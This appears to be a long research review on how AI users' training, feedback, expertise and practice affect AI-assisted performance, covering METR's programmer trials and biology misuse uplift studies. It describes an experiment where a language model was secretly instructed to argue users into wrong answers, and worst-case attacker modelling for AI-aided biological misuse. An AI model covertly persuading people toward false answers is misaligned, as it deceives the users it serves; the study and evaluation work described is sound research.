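People may trust an AI more as it keeps giving good answers, and a warning may become less effective over that time. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, people without accuracy information made more mistakes in the second half of the AI-assisted samples than in the first, while those who knew about the 20% error rate stayed about as cautious throughout. In the third experiment, mistakes increased in the warned group too.

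Growing trust and a fading memory of the warning would both produce that increase, and the experiment's results can't be used to distinguish between them. Repeating the warning halfway through for a random half of the participants would help, because the reminder should restore their caution if they had only forgotten it.

How long people use an AI may matter less than what they experience while using it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people used a fault-finding aid before it failed and whether they had already seen it fail. Failures had stronger effects than good experiences. If the same is true in AI training, a trainee who has seen the AI fail could stay cautious for some time, but one who has only read about failures may not.

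Researchers know little about how long the benefit of training lasts. Skitka, the Berlin group, and Vicente and Matute all taught or warned people and tested them in the same session. Their results therefore show only the immediate effects of training, and an employee who took a course months ago may remember much less of it.

### People who think they are doing well

Someone who believes an answer is right has no reason to check it. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2026), 246 people used ChatGPT to solve logic problems from a law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population that had worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. People with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately.

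The researchers measured AI literacy with a questionnaire and did not teach anyone, so this finding does not show that lessons cause overconfidence. Confident people may have rated themselves higher on both the questionnaire and the test. Still, the finding counts against the idea that people who know more about AI will automatically notice when it has misled them. It also suggests that researchers should not use participants' own estimates of their performance to decide whether a course has worked.

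### Learning from outcomes

Although people often ignore warnings, they can learn from seeing that an AI was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model that had secret instructions to argue for a particular answer. After each conversation, they answered the question again.

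The model argued for the right answer in the first four conversations with some participants, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. The first experiment told participants the correct answer after each conversation, and the second did not. Both ended with a question on which people were unsure. The third experiment randomly assigned who received feedback and ended with the question that each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model always argued for a wrong answer in that conversation.

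| Final question | Switched after four right answers from the model | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Feedback clearly made a difference. Without it, people followed a model that had been wrong four times about as readily as one that had been right four times. They had all read an instruction to think critically because the model might not always be correct, but this general warning did not protect them.

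Feedback also didn't stop many participants from relying on the model. Among unsure participants, 61% still adopted the model's answer after watching it fail four times in a row. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because unsure people often change their minds anyway. Among confident participants, 21% switched, compared with about 3% expected by chance. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but the group had only about 50 people.

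Part of the remaining reliance seems to come from conversation itself. In the third experiment, some participants received a one-line hint from the AI instead of a discussion. After four wrong hints with feedback, only 6% of them followed the fifth. A fluent argument can apparently reduce the distrust that a bad record creates. If so, the alarms and brief instructions in the older automation studies may have been easier to resist than a chatbot.

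Feedback also had a drawback in the same experiment. After feedback showed participants that the model had been right four times, 67% gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% of those who received no feedback. Most AI products are right far more often than they are wrong, so accurate feedback on everyday questions would mostly teach people to trust them, and could leave users less prepared for the occasional error.

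Conversations with the model made people more confident but not more accurate. On the final question of the first experiment, average confidence rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Participants who had seen four wrong answers rated the model's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but most of them still followed it.

Some features of these experiments probably made people easier to persuade. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and most were students with little reason to care about questions such as how smooth a billiard ball is. The model's answers were also meant to persuade them, whereas ordinary chatbots' mistakes usually aren't meant to mislead. But real users rarely see four clear failures in a row followed immediately by the correct answers, so the experiments gave people an unusually good chance to learn.

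### Do ordinary products give this feedback?

Jones and colleagues think such feedback is rare outside the laboratory. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting mistakes. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A job rejection could be due to the chatbot's advice, the applicant or the competition. Some questions, such as what a friend meant by a remark, may never get a definite answer.

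Control room operators can find out when an aid has made a mistake. When the aid in the Berlin simulation missed a fault, the readings eventually went out of range. Among students who had only heard about failures, omission errors fell from 80% at the first missed alarm to 22% at the second, so they learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from the special training. Programmers similarly find out that a chatbot made a mistake when its code doesn't run. But a patient whose symptoms go away by themselves may never find out that the chatbot named the wrong illness.

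An experiment that reveals the correct answer after every question gives participants feedback that most products don't provide, so it doesn't test the product as deployed, even if the participants are untrained. A training course can provide this feedback through sample cases with known answers. The cases should include some that the AI gets wrong, of the same kinds that users will meet later, so that the course doesn't teach blind trust.

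### What subject expertise adds

Training in AI does not give people the subject knowledge they need to form their own answer and compare it with the AI's. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's article for MIT News, describes a study of skin disease in which researchers showed medical images and an AI's predictions to laypeople and primary care clinicians. Some participants also saw an explanation, such as similar images, a heat map of the important regions, or a language model's reasoning. Laypeople became more accurate, but mainly because they deferred to a model that was usually right. They believed the language model's reasoning whether it was right or wrong, and found it more convincing when it was vague. The reasoning also made them more confident in their wrong answers.

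Incorrect advice did not mislead the clinicians in the way it misled laypeople, and the clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, explained that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, whereas laypeople may use the explanation to form an opinion. That is plausible, but some of the difference may come from the tasks, since laypeople decided whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians had the harder job of listing possible diseases.

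In the tutoring experiment, professional tutors and laypeople judged whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively. When the AI gave a wrong verdict without an explanation, the professionals were wrong 66% of the time and the laypeople 76%. On the questions the AI got wrong, both groups made mistakes slightly more than half the time even when they could not see its verdict. Seeing it added about 14 percentage points to the professionals' error rate and 22 to the laypeople's, so expertise reduced the effect of the AI's mistakes but did not eliminate it.

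When the AI added written reasoning, the tutors' error rate on its wrong verdicts rose to 75%, and they no longer did significantly better than laypeople. Tutors also overruled the AI more often when it was right. With a version that highlighted important words, tutors got 71% of all decisions right and laypeople got 76%. Everyone had just completed a short lesson on effective praise, which may have reduced the tutors' knowledge advantage.

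Modest expertise may give no protection. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at first, but the model persuaded them just as easily as less knowledgeable people. Few of them were real experts, however, since only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced".

Real experts, like the tutors, may be too quick to overrule a good answer, so a course for doctors should probably spend more time on when to accept advice than a course for patients would.

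### Making the product prompt the checking

If knowledge does not reliably lead people to check an AI's suggestions, developers can build the check into the product. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept a suggestion. Some participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

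People who enjoy effortful thinking may need the help least. Jones and colleagues found that they tended to resist persuasion more when the product did nothing to encourage such thinking. A commercial developer also risks losing customers who dislike being slowed down.

In the newer skin disease study, people deferred more to the AI when they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis. The researchers suggest asking for the user's diagnosis first and then having the AI point out other possibilities. Skitka's "Verify" message probably failed because people could ignore it, whereas they cannot skip a box that requires an answer.

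Other experiments make answering before consulting the AI look less promising as a general solution. In ChatBench, answering first made almost no difference to people who used GPT-4o. In the trial of a redesigned diagnostic system, doctors who went first did no better than those who saw the AI's analysis first. When doctors went first, the AI also tended to repeat their ideas. Developers could avoid this repetition by hiding the user's answer from the model until it has produced its own.

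Forcing people to answer first also does little for those who have no idea what the answer is. A dermatologist can commit to a diagnosis, but a parent looking at a rash may only be able to guess. It might be more useful to ask the parent for facts that are easy to observe, such as whether the rash fades under pressure, and to explain plainly which answers mean the child needs a doctor. Researchers would have to test this approach on untrained parents, because they are the people it is supposed to protect.

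## Do users learn by themselves, and how fast?

A study that gives people an unfamiliar AI product and tests them immediately measures their first hour with it. Most real use happens later, after people have picked up habits on their own. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults said they used AI every day. A critic of as-deployed studies can therefore object that first-time participants aren't the deployed users either, and that researchers who want to test actual users should recruit people who have had the product for months.

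How much this learning matters depends on how often people use the product. An office worker may consult the same chatbot thousands of times, but a parent may ask one about a rash only once or twice, so for the parent the first session is the right one to study.

### Learning, novelty and dependence

People who keep using a product learn what it does well and how to word their requests. The novelty also wears off, which can make results better or worse. New users may waste time trying the tool on jobs it is bad at, or work harder than usual because it is fun. People may also come to depend on the AI, checking its answers less or losing skills they no longer practise.

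Some participants in *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026), an experiment on learning with AI, described growing dependence. One with constant access to the AI felt "lazier than before". Another found it helpful at first but, when tired and under pressure to finish, began to believe its answers without checking them against the text. These are only impressions, and tiredness may explain why the second participant didn't check.

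AI can save people more time because they have learned to use it better or because they have become slower without it. Suppose a report takes someone 60 minutes to write, with or without AI. If practice cuts the time with AI to 50 minutes, AI now saves 17%. But if the time with AI stays at 60 minutes and the time without it rises to 72 because the person is out of practice, AI also saves 17%, although the person works no faster than before. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they know how quickly the person worked at the start.

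### METR's trial of experienced programmers

The best-known dispute about practice concerns a trial by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 programmers who contribute to large, public software projects. On average, the programmers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

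The developers listed real jobs they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI for each job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and an agent that can search and edit files by itself, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They finished 246 jobs, which took an average of two hours each.

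| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The estimate relies on the developers' own records of their time, but screen recordings gave a very similar result.

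Even at the end of the study, the developers believed AI had saved them a fifth of their time. They couldn't see how long the same job would have taken without AI, so they lacked the feedback that might have taught them when not to use it.

Nearly all the developers (93%) had used tools like ChatGPT before, most for tens or hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor. Before starting, each had a 30-minute call about the study that included basic training in Cursor. They passed the training once they could get the agent to change a file in their own project, accept the change and undo it. The researchers later sent occasional tips, such as pointing the agent to the relevant files. Cursor's customers ordinarily get less help than this, so the trial was not strictly an as-deployed study. But the call taught the developers how to operate the tool, not which tasks to give it.

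### Would more practice have reversed the result?

The programmer Simon Willison suspected that AI tools take much longer to master than most people expect, and that the trial had tested developers while they were still learning. He pointed out that more than half had never used Cursor, and that one of the developers who gained most from AI was also among the most experienced with it.

Nate Rush, who helped lead the trial, replied that some earlier studies had found that AI sped up developers who had no more experience with their tools than those in this trial, so inexperience could not explain the different result. He added that the experts who forecast a large saving had known how much experience the developers had. He also argued that if the developers had used AI far more, they might have become worse at programming without it, which would have made AI seem more helpful, as in the example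 of the 72-minute report. Rush accepted that some skills may take hundreds of hours to learn, and that the trial could not test this.

The trial's data count against a short learning curve. AI slowed developers who already knew Cursor about as much as those who didn't, and leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. The researchers also found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of using Cursor.

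The paper had data from only one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, and that developer worked faster with AI. After publication, a second developer corrected their own reported experience to over 100 hours of Cursor use before the study. AI had slowed that developer down. Including both changes the estimate for the most experienced users from about 25% faster with AI to roughly no difference. Two people are too few to show what long practice does, but the correction removes most of the trial's only evidence that it helps.

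Willison agreed that no single factor was likely to explain the result, but the one that stood out most to him was how well the developers knew their own projects. The trial offers some support for this, since AI slowed people more on the kinds of task they knew best. If someone already knows which line to change, asking an AI, even skilfully, may take longer than making the change themselves.

### When people refuse to work without AI

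METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new developers. When METR (2026) reported on it in February, the developers had worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

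The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is weak evidence that practice helped. The tools had also improved, six of the original 16 developers were missing, and the new interval includes zero. METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

More developers than before refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Those who agreed were presumably less enthusiastic about AI on average, so the trial missed many of the people who expected the most from it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

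Of the developers who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some jobs because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided jobs that would take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it, which is 90% less time. Some developers also left jobs unfinished after learning that they could not use AI for them, and one finished none of those jobs. METR therefore thinks that its estimates probably understate the true benefit.

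The new tools also made it harder to measure how long tasks took. Developers often did something else while an agent worked, and some had trouble saying how long the original task had taken.

The refusals are a general problem in testing experienced users, because the more people rely on a product, the harder it is to find a control group that will go without it. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to "taking an Uber". Surgeons similarly become unwilling to randomise patients once they prefer one operation.

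METR listed several alternatives. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Researchers could also give everyone the same fixed job, so that nobody can hold back jobs where AI would help most. Assigning each developer to use AI for all of their work or none of it would solve the same problem, but even more developers might refuse, and the trial would need more people to detect an effect.

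METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which nobody had to give up AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, using either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as the others did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This design avoids the refusals, but it doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

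Surveys do without a control group by asking people to imagine working without AI. In the spring of 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times as much value, depending on the wording, and people with more AI experience reported larger gains. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. But the developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points. Respondents who worked at METR, many of whom presumably knew this, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would at least show whether the gains they predict match the gains they later report.

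### Do people with months of practice succeed more often?

AI companies can compare new and experienced users without asking anyone to stop using AI. Anthropic (2026) did this in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its chatbot Claude. It analysed conversations from one week in February 2026 and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The experienced users' conversations were about five percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference was about three points between people doing the same narrow kind of task, and four points after Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the country and the type of use.

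Anthropic says this is consistent with people learning by doing, but acknowledges two other explanations. Early users may have been more technically skilled from the start (a cohort effect), and people who got poor results may have left, so that the data include only those who did well enough to stay (survivorship bias).

An invented example shows how survivorship could produce a gap of this size. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half of them succeed in 70% of their conversations and the other half in 50%, for an average of 60%, and nobody improves over time. After six months, 40 of the more successful people remain but only 20 of the less successful. The average among those who remain is (40 × 70 + 20 × 50) / 60, or about 63%. A company comparing them with a new group similar to the original 100 would find the experienced users ahead by about three points.

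Adjusting for the task does not remove this problem, because people with different abilities can bring the same task. Whether a conversation succeeded is also uncertain, because Claude itself judged this from the text. As the Oxford trial showed, people may get a good answer and still make a bad decision.

Following the same people from the day they sign up would remove the differences between early and late users. But their results might improve because the company released a better model in the meantime. Comparing them with newcomers who start on the later date would show how much of the improvement comes from the model, provided the newcomers resemble the people who signed up earlier.

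In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), students with one to two years of AI use and those with two to three years reported similar gains in creativity and independent thinking, while those with more than three years reported much larger gains. The paper cautions that these are comparisons between groups, not measurements of change. The most experienced students took up AI unusually early, and may already have been more curious or independent than the others.

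### The untrained population is changing

More than a billion people now use AI, and what untrained users know about it changes from year to year. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) reports that each new group of students in a Python course arrived knowing more about AI than the last. Earlier students mostly asked for code in short exchanges, while later ones more often worked in several steps and used the AI to check things. Their grades were broadly similar, though, so more familiarity did not clearly lead to better results.

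A product's users can also become less expert as a group. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the share of conversations on Claude's website that were personal rose from 35% to 42%, partly because more casual users had joined. The average schooling needed to understand a user's message fell slightly, from 12.2 to 11.9 years. So a random sample of a product's untrained users can go out of date within months, even if no individual user changes.

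Experienced users become beginners when they switch to new products. The workers in METR's survey had used AI for programming for an average of 19 months, but agents for only seven. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, found that AI features shortened a complex task by about 21% for Google engineers, but cautioned that the effect might not hold for other tools or at other times.

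Old habits can even be harmful with a new model. A person who learned in 2024 that a chatbot was bad at arithmetic may still redo every sum by hand after the developer has fixed the problem. Someone who learned that wrong answers tend to be vague may trust a newer model whose mistakes are precise and detailed. In the Berlin experiments, people became wary of the function they had seen fail, which protects them only while that function remains the weak one. A study of experienced users should therefore report which models they learned on, as well as how long they have used AI.

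### Studies that can measure learning

The simplest way to measure learning is to test people more than once. For example, researchers could randomly assign office workers to write ten similar reports with or without AI.

| Average time per report | First session | Tenth session |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60 minutes | 57 minutes |
| With AI | 66 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Effect of AI | +6 minutes | −9 minutes |

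A study would find that AI makes people 10% slower if it measured only the first session, and that AI saves them 16% of their time if it measured only the tenth. If the effect changes by the same amount each session, AI starts to save time in the fifth session, but people don't make up the time they lost earlier until the ninth. Someone who gave up after four sessions would have lost 14 minutes in total.

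The researchers need the group without AI in every session because people also get faster just by writing more reports. People with AI became 18 minutes faster and people without it became three minutes faster, so about 15 minutes of the improvement comes from learning to use the AI. The researchers should also keep testing people who stop using it. Otherwise the tenth session would include only people whom the AI suited.

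*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) tested an AI agent with developers at a company on two separate days. On the first day, their code was worse than code written without AI, and their inexperience with agents was a major reason. By the second day, the gap had narrowed for code quality and readability but mostly remained for whether the code did what it should. The researchers had also reconfigured the agent between the two days, so some of the improvement came from that change rather than from the developers' learning.

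Some changes take longer to appear. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier research recommending that studies last at least four weeks, because change may not be steady. The trial of ChatGPT's emotional effects lasted that long. Repeated questionnaires alone may not show what has changed. In *Tailored to you*, participants rated the chatbot as more competent with each session and felt closer to it, but they may have learned to use it better or only come to trust it more.

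To separate practice from improvements in the model, researchers could give a random half of participants the product now and the rest ten weeks later. Everyone would then do the same tasks with the same version. Because chance decided who had ten weeks of practice, the difference between the groups would not reflect who chose to start early. The second group might accept a delay more readily than a permanent ban.

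An easier option is to report results separately by prior experience, as *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) does for software projects. Coding agents clearly sped up development only in projects that were new to AI, but they made the code more complex in both groups. Teams that already used AI had probably gained some of the benefit beforehand. A single average would have hidden this difference in speed gains. However, the teams chose when to adopt AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

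Testing people again after a delay, without AI, can reveal dependence. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) randomly allowed or forbade students to use AI while learning. About a week later, all the students took a test and wrote an essay without it. Researchers could add a similar test to the office-worker example. If the AI group took 62 minutes to write a report unaided, compared with 57 for people who had never had AI, they would have lost some skill or missed out on practice, even though they were faster with AI.

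Repeated tests would also show how long a lesson remains useful. If untrained users catch up with trained ones by the tenth session, the lesson only spared the trained users some early mistakes. That could still be valuable if early mistakes are dangerous or make people give up. Untrained users are less likely to catch up in spotting wrong answers, since ordinary use often doesn't reveal which answers were wrong. A lesson in that skill could therefore stay useful for much longer.

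## Which users should be tested when the danger is deliberate misuse?

Which users a study should test depends on the danger it is studying. If the danger is deliberate misuse, testing only unskilled users can make a product look too safe, because somebody who wants to cause harm with AI can take a course, practise for months or find a skilled partner. Testing only trained users is a mistake when the danger is an accident. People who ask a chatbot about a rash once or twice a year may never become skilled, and the product can look safer than it is for them.

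Researchers investigate misuse with **uplift studies**, which measure how much access to an AI system improves people's ability to do a task, often a dangerous one. Typically, one group gets AI and the internet, another gets only the internet, and both attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such studies or were running them in the summer of 2025. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed were about worst-case misuse, while others covered subjects such as medicine and software. The word "uplift" implies that AI helps, but METR's trial of experienced programmers showed that it doesn't always.

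### Worst case and typical case

A **typical-case estimate** is the average effect of AI on the people likely to attempt a task, with whatever skill they have. A **worst-case estimate** is the effect on the people who would benefit most from it, because they use it well, have plenty of time and badly want to succeed.

The typical-case and worst-case estimates can differ greatly. Suppose 1,000 people attempt something harmful, and 2% of them would succeed without AI. AI raises the chance of success to 3% for the 950 who use it clumsily and to 22% for the 50 who use it well. The typical-case estimate, averaged over everyone, is an increase of about two percentage points, while the worst-case estimate, for the skilled users alone, is 20. The skilled users are only 5% of the total but account for about half of the extra successes. A study that gave AI to 50 people chosen at random from this population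 would include only about two or three skilled users.

The average effect across users can hide most of the danger. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) criticizes uplift studies for relying largely on aggregate effect sizes and controlled laboratory conditions.

The type of harm determines which estimate matters more. The damage from fraudulent emails adds up across many offenders, most of them not especially skilled, so an estimate for typical users is useful. If a single success could kill thousands of people, the few most capable users matter much more than the average user.

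The choice of participants also determines what a result can rule out. If untrained novices benefit a lot from an AI, people who use it better will probably benefit too, which is good reason to worry. If the novices gain nothing, skilled users may still gain a great deal. Finding no benefit among skilled users is fairly reassuring, but a large benefit doesn't show how many people could achieve it. The consulting experiment also suggested that researchers can't assume a lesson makes people more capable.

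The worst-case user isn't necessarily an expert in the subject either. AI may add little for a professional biologist who can already do what it would help a novice do, but a biologist with AI might manage something that no novice could. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that researchers should start from an explicit threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want and what resources they have. The threat model then determines whom to test and what counts as success.

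### Advice from people who run uplift studies

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI companies report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It mainly covers tests without users, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with several experts who had worked on them. For "maximal capability evaluations", which are meant to find the most that people could do with a model, most of the experts thought that participants should receive AI training or already be familiar with AI. Untrained participants may overlook useful features, such as the option to show the AI a photograph of an experiment that has gone wrong.

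The appendix suggests training both groups. A course for the AI group alone could also teach its members some chemistry or biology, which would inflate the difference between the groups.

The appendix doesn't specify how much training is enough, and skill with AI is only part of what makes a user the worst case. Attackers may also be highly motivated, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend paying participants properly and offering bonuses for reaching milestones. Some of the experts had seen participants rely too much on AI and forget that they could also search the internet, so a course meant to produce capable users should cover when not to use AI.

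Researchers can't recruit actual terrorists, so they test substitutes. AI companies sometimes test their own employees, who may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers. Others test people with security clearance, who may know far more about the subject. Both groups are convenient, but a study of either represents the worst case only for attackers with similar abilities.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

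In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) trained all participants before randomly assigning them to groups. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants used safe materials to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus.

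All 153 participants first took a four-hour course on using LLMs. It covered prompting, features such as image analysis, and how to deal with invented answers, but none of its examples came from the study's tasks. The researchers then gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked.

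Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no clear benefit from AI, but its results are consistent with anything from a fall of about three quarters in the success rate to an increase to more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

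The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. They calculated that with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this sort 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (Under the model's assumptions, the true value has a 95% chance of lying in that range.) People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish. These results most plausibly reflect a modest benefit, though they don't rule out a fairly large one.

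Since both groups took the course, the trial can't show what it contributed.

### Do four hours make a skilled user?

The physicians in the Pakistani trials had 20 hours of training, five times as much as the novices. But the novices with AI then spent up to 156 hours in the laboratory (39 sessions of four hours each) and sent the models an average of 23 messages a day. By the end they were hardly beginners with AI, although they spent much of that time on manual work.

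Many of them still seem to have made limited use of the AI. Some barely used it, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. About 40% never uploaded an image, even though the course had included exercises on it. That figure leaves out images sent to Claude, which the researchers could not count.

Hong and colleagues suspect that participants needed more prompting skill than they had, and suggest longer and more frequent training in future studies. They also caution that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. That caution seems right, because four hours of general advice followed by unsupervised practice produces someone closer to a typical student than to a determined attacker.

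However, the evidence that poor prompting held people back is weak. On the one task with enough successes to analyse, heavier users of AI did not do significantly better than lighter users. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial advantage, and heavy use is an unreliable sign of skill because people who are stuck may also send more messages.

The models' limits are another possible explanation. On one task they often gave incorrect answers, which novices would have had trouble noticing. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a movement from a video than from written instructions. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

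A more direct test would recruit people who use AI expertly in their jobs but know no biology, and randomly assign some of them to use it for the tasks. Another would randomly assign novices to a four-hour or a several-week course in using AI, and then give all of them AI for the tasks. If the longer course made no difference, the models or the manual work would more likely be the obstacle.

Such trials would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 5% to 10%, researchers would need more than 400 people in each group, each taking part for about eight weeks. Measuring how far people get, instead of only whether they finish, would reduce that number. Picking out the best performers afterwards and treating them as the worst case would be an unsound shortcut, because when only four people in a group succeed, nobody can tell how much of their success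 was skill and how much was luck.

In a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues gave ten employees without laboratory experience a harmless task, and randomly chose five to have ChatGPT as well as the internet. A specialist could help people who got stuck, for example by helping them write another prompt. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

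An attacker might have a more knowledgeable partner, so a study with expert help could be a reasonable test of that threat. But the specialists could help people in either group, which makes it hard to separate the AI's contribution from theirs. With five people in each group, one person's result also changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. The pilot was more useful for seeing where people get stuck. For example, an earlier version of the AI kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, a mistake that a novice can spot.

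### Novices at a computer

AI made a much larger difference when the work was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested two groups of biology novices on eight sets of questions and computer tasks. Ten people, mostly from the arts and social sciences, answered many written questions, alternating between having AI and only the internet. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one longer task each, with or without AI.

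| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 10 and 47, in separate groups |
| Preparation for using AI | Four-hour course for everyone | No course described; some had experience of prompting or testing models |
| Time | Eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest task |
| Success or accuracy with AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |
| Success or accuracy without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
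| Effect of AI (95% confidence interval) | Success rate 0.79 times as high (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) |

Novices' accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high with AI as without it. The paper's abstract describes novices with AI as 4.16 times "more accurate", but that figure is a ratio of odds.

The difference between the studies is more likely due to the type of work than to training or the models, because a model can supply a whole written answer but can't handle equipment. Participants whose study described no training course gained much more than those who had taken one, and the models were mostly of the same generation.

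In the computer-based study, ten people answered questions from a pool of about 200, so the study supports conclusions about the questions better than conclusions about novices in general. If two or three of them were unusually good at prompting, the average could be well above that of a typical novice. Zhang and colleagues also paid most of the people who did the written tasks by the hour, with no reward for correct answers, which gave them a different motivation from a real attacker's.

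Even so, their result probably understates the worst case. On one set of questions, novices with AI scored 25% while a model alone scored 49%. On another, the scores were 42% and 61%. Many of the novices would have scored higher by giving the model the question and copying its answer, as would many people in ChatBench. For written questions, the best available model's score is therefore a reasonable minimum for what a skilled user could achieve, provided that person knows which model to trust. Users can also improve on the models' answers. On one set of very difficult questions, novices with AI scored 28%, while no model scored above 21%. A model's score alone doesn't set a minimum for laboratory work, because a person still has to carry out the procedures.

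### Present and future users

The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw uneven AI literacy as a problem for both external and internal validity. One, from an AI company, expected little uplift in a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. A study of complete beginners would then give the wrong answer about anyone with more experience. Uneven skill can also distort the comparison within a study if one group happens to get more of the experienced users. Random assignment will usually prevent a serious imbalance when each group has 77 people, but often won't when each has five.

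The interviewees suggested several remedies, which suit different purposes. Admitting only proficient users works for a worst-case estimate. For a typical-case estimate, it is better to keep everyone and randomly assign experienced and inexperienced people separately to balance the groups. Introductory training makes participants more alike, but they then no longer represent untrained people.

One interviewee complained that people confuse how well people can use an AI for a task now with how well they could use it in a few years, when they have become much better at using AI. A study measures the first, but those deciding whether to release a model often want to know the second. The second is especially important for models whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are public, because such releases are often irreversible, as McCaslin and colleagues point out.

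Tests with trained participants can give a rough idea of what ordinary users will be able to do in the future, since ordinary users may eventually know what only trained ones know today. These tests may still underestimate future users, who will also have better software built around the model. Both of the larger biology studies used models from 2025, so they provide little evidence of how much current models could help a novice.

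Planning for the worst case can also go too far. If researchers assume enough skill, time and outside help, almost any capable model looks dangerous, and restricting it burdens the many people who use it legitimately. According to Zhang and colleagues, the results of Anthropic's own trials with novices contributed to its decision to give Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety classification. A worst-case estimate is much more useful for such decisions if it comes with a rough idea of how many people have the necessary skill.

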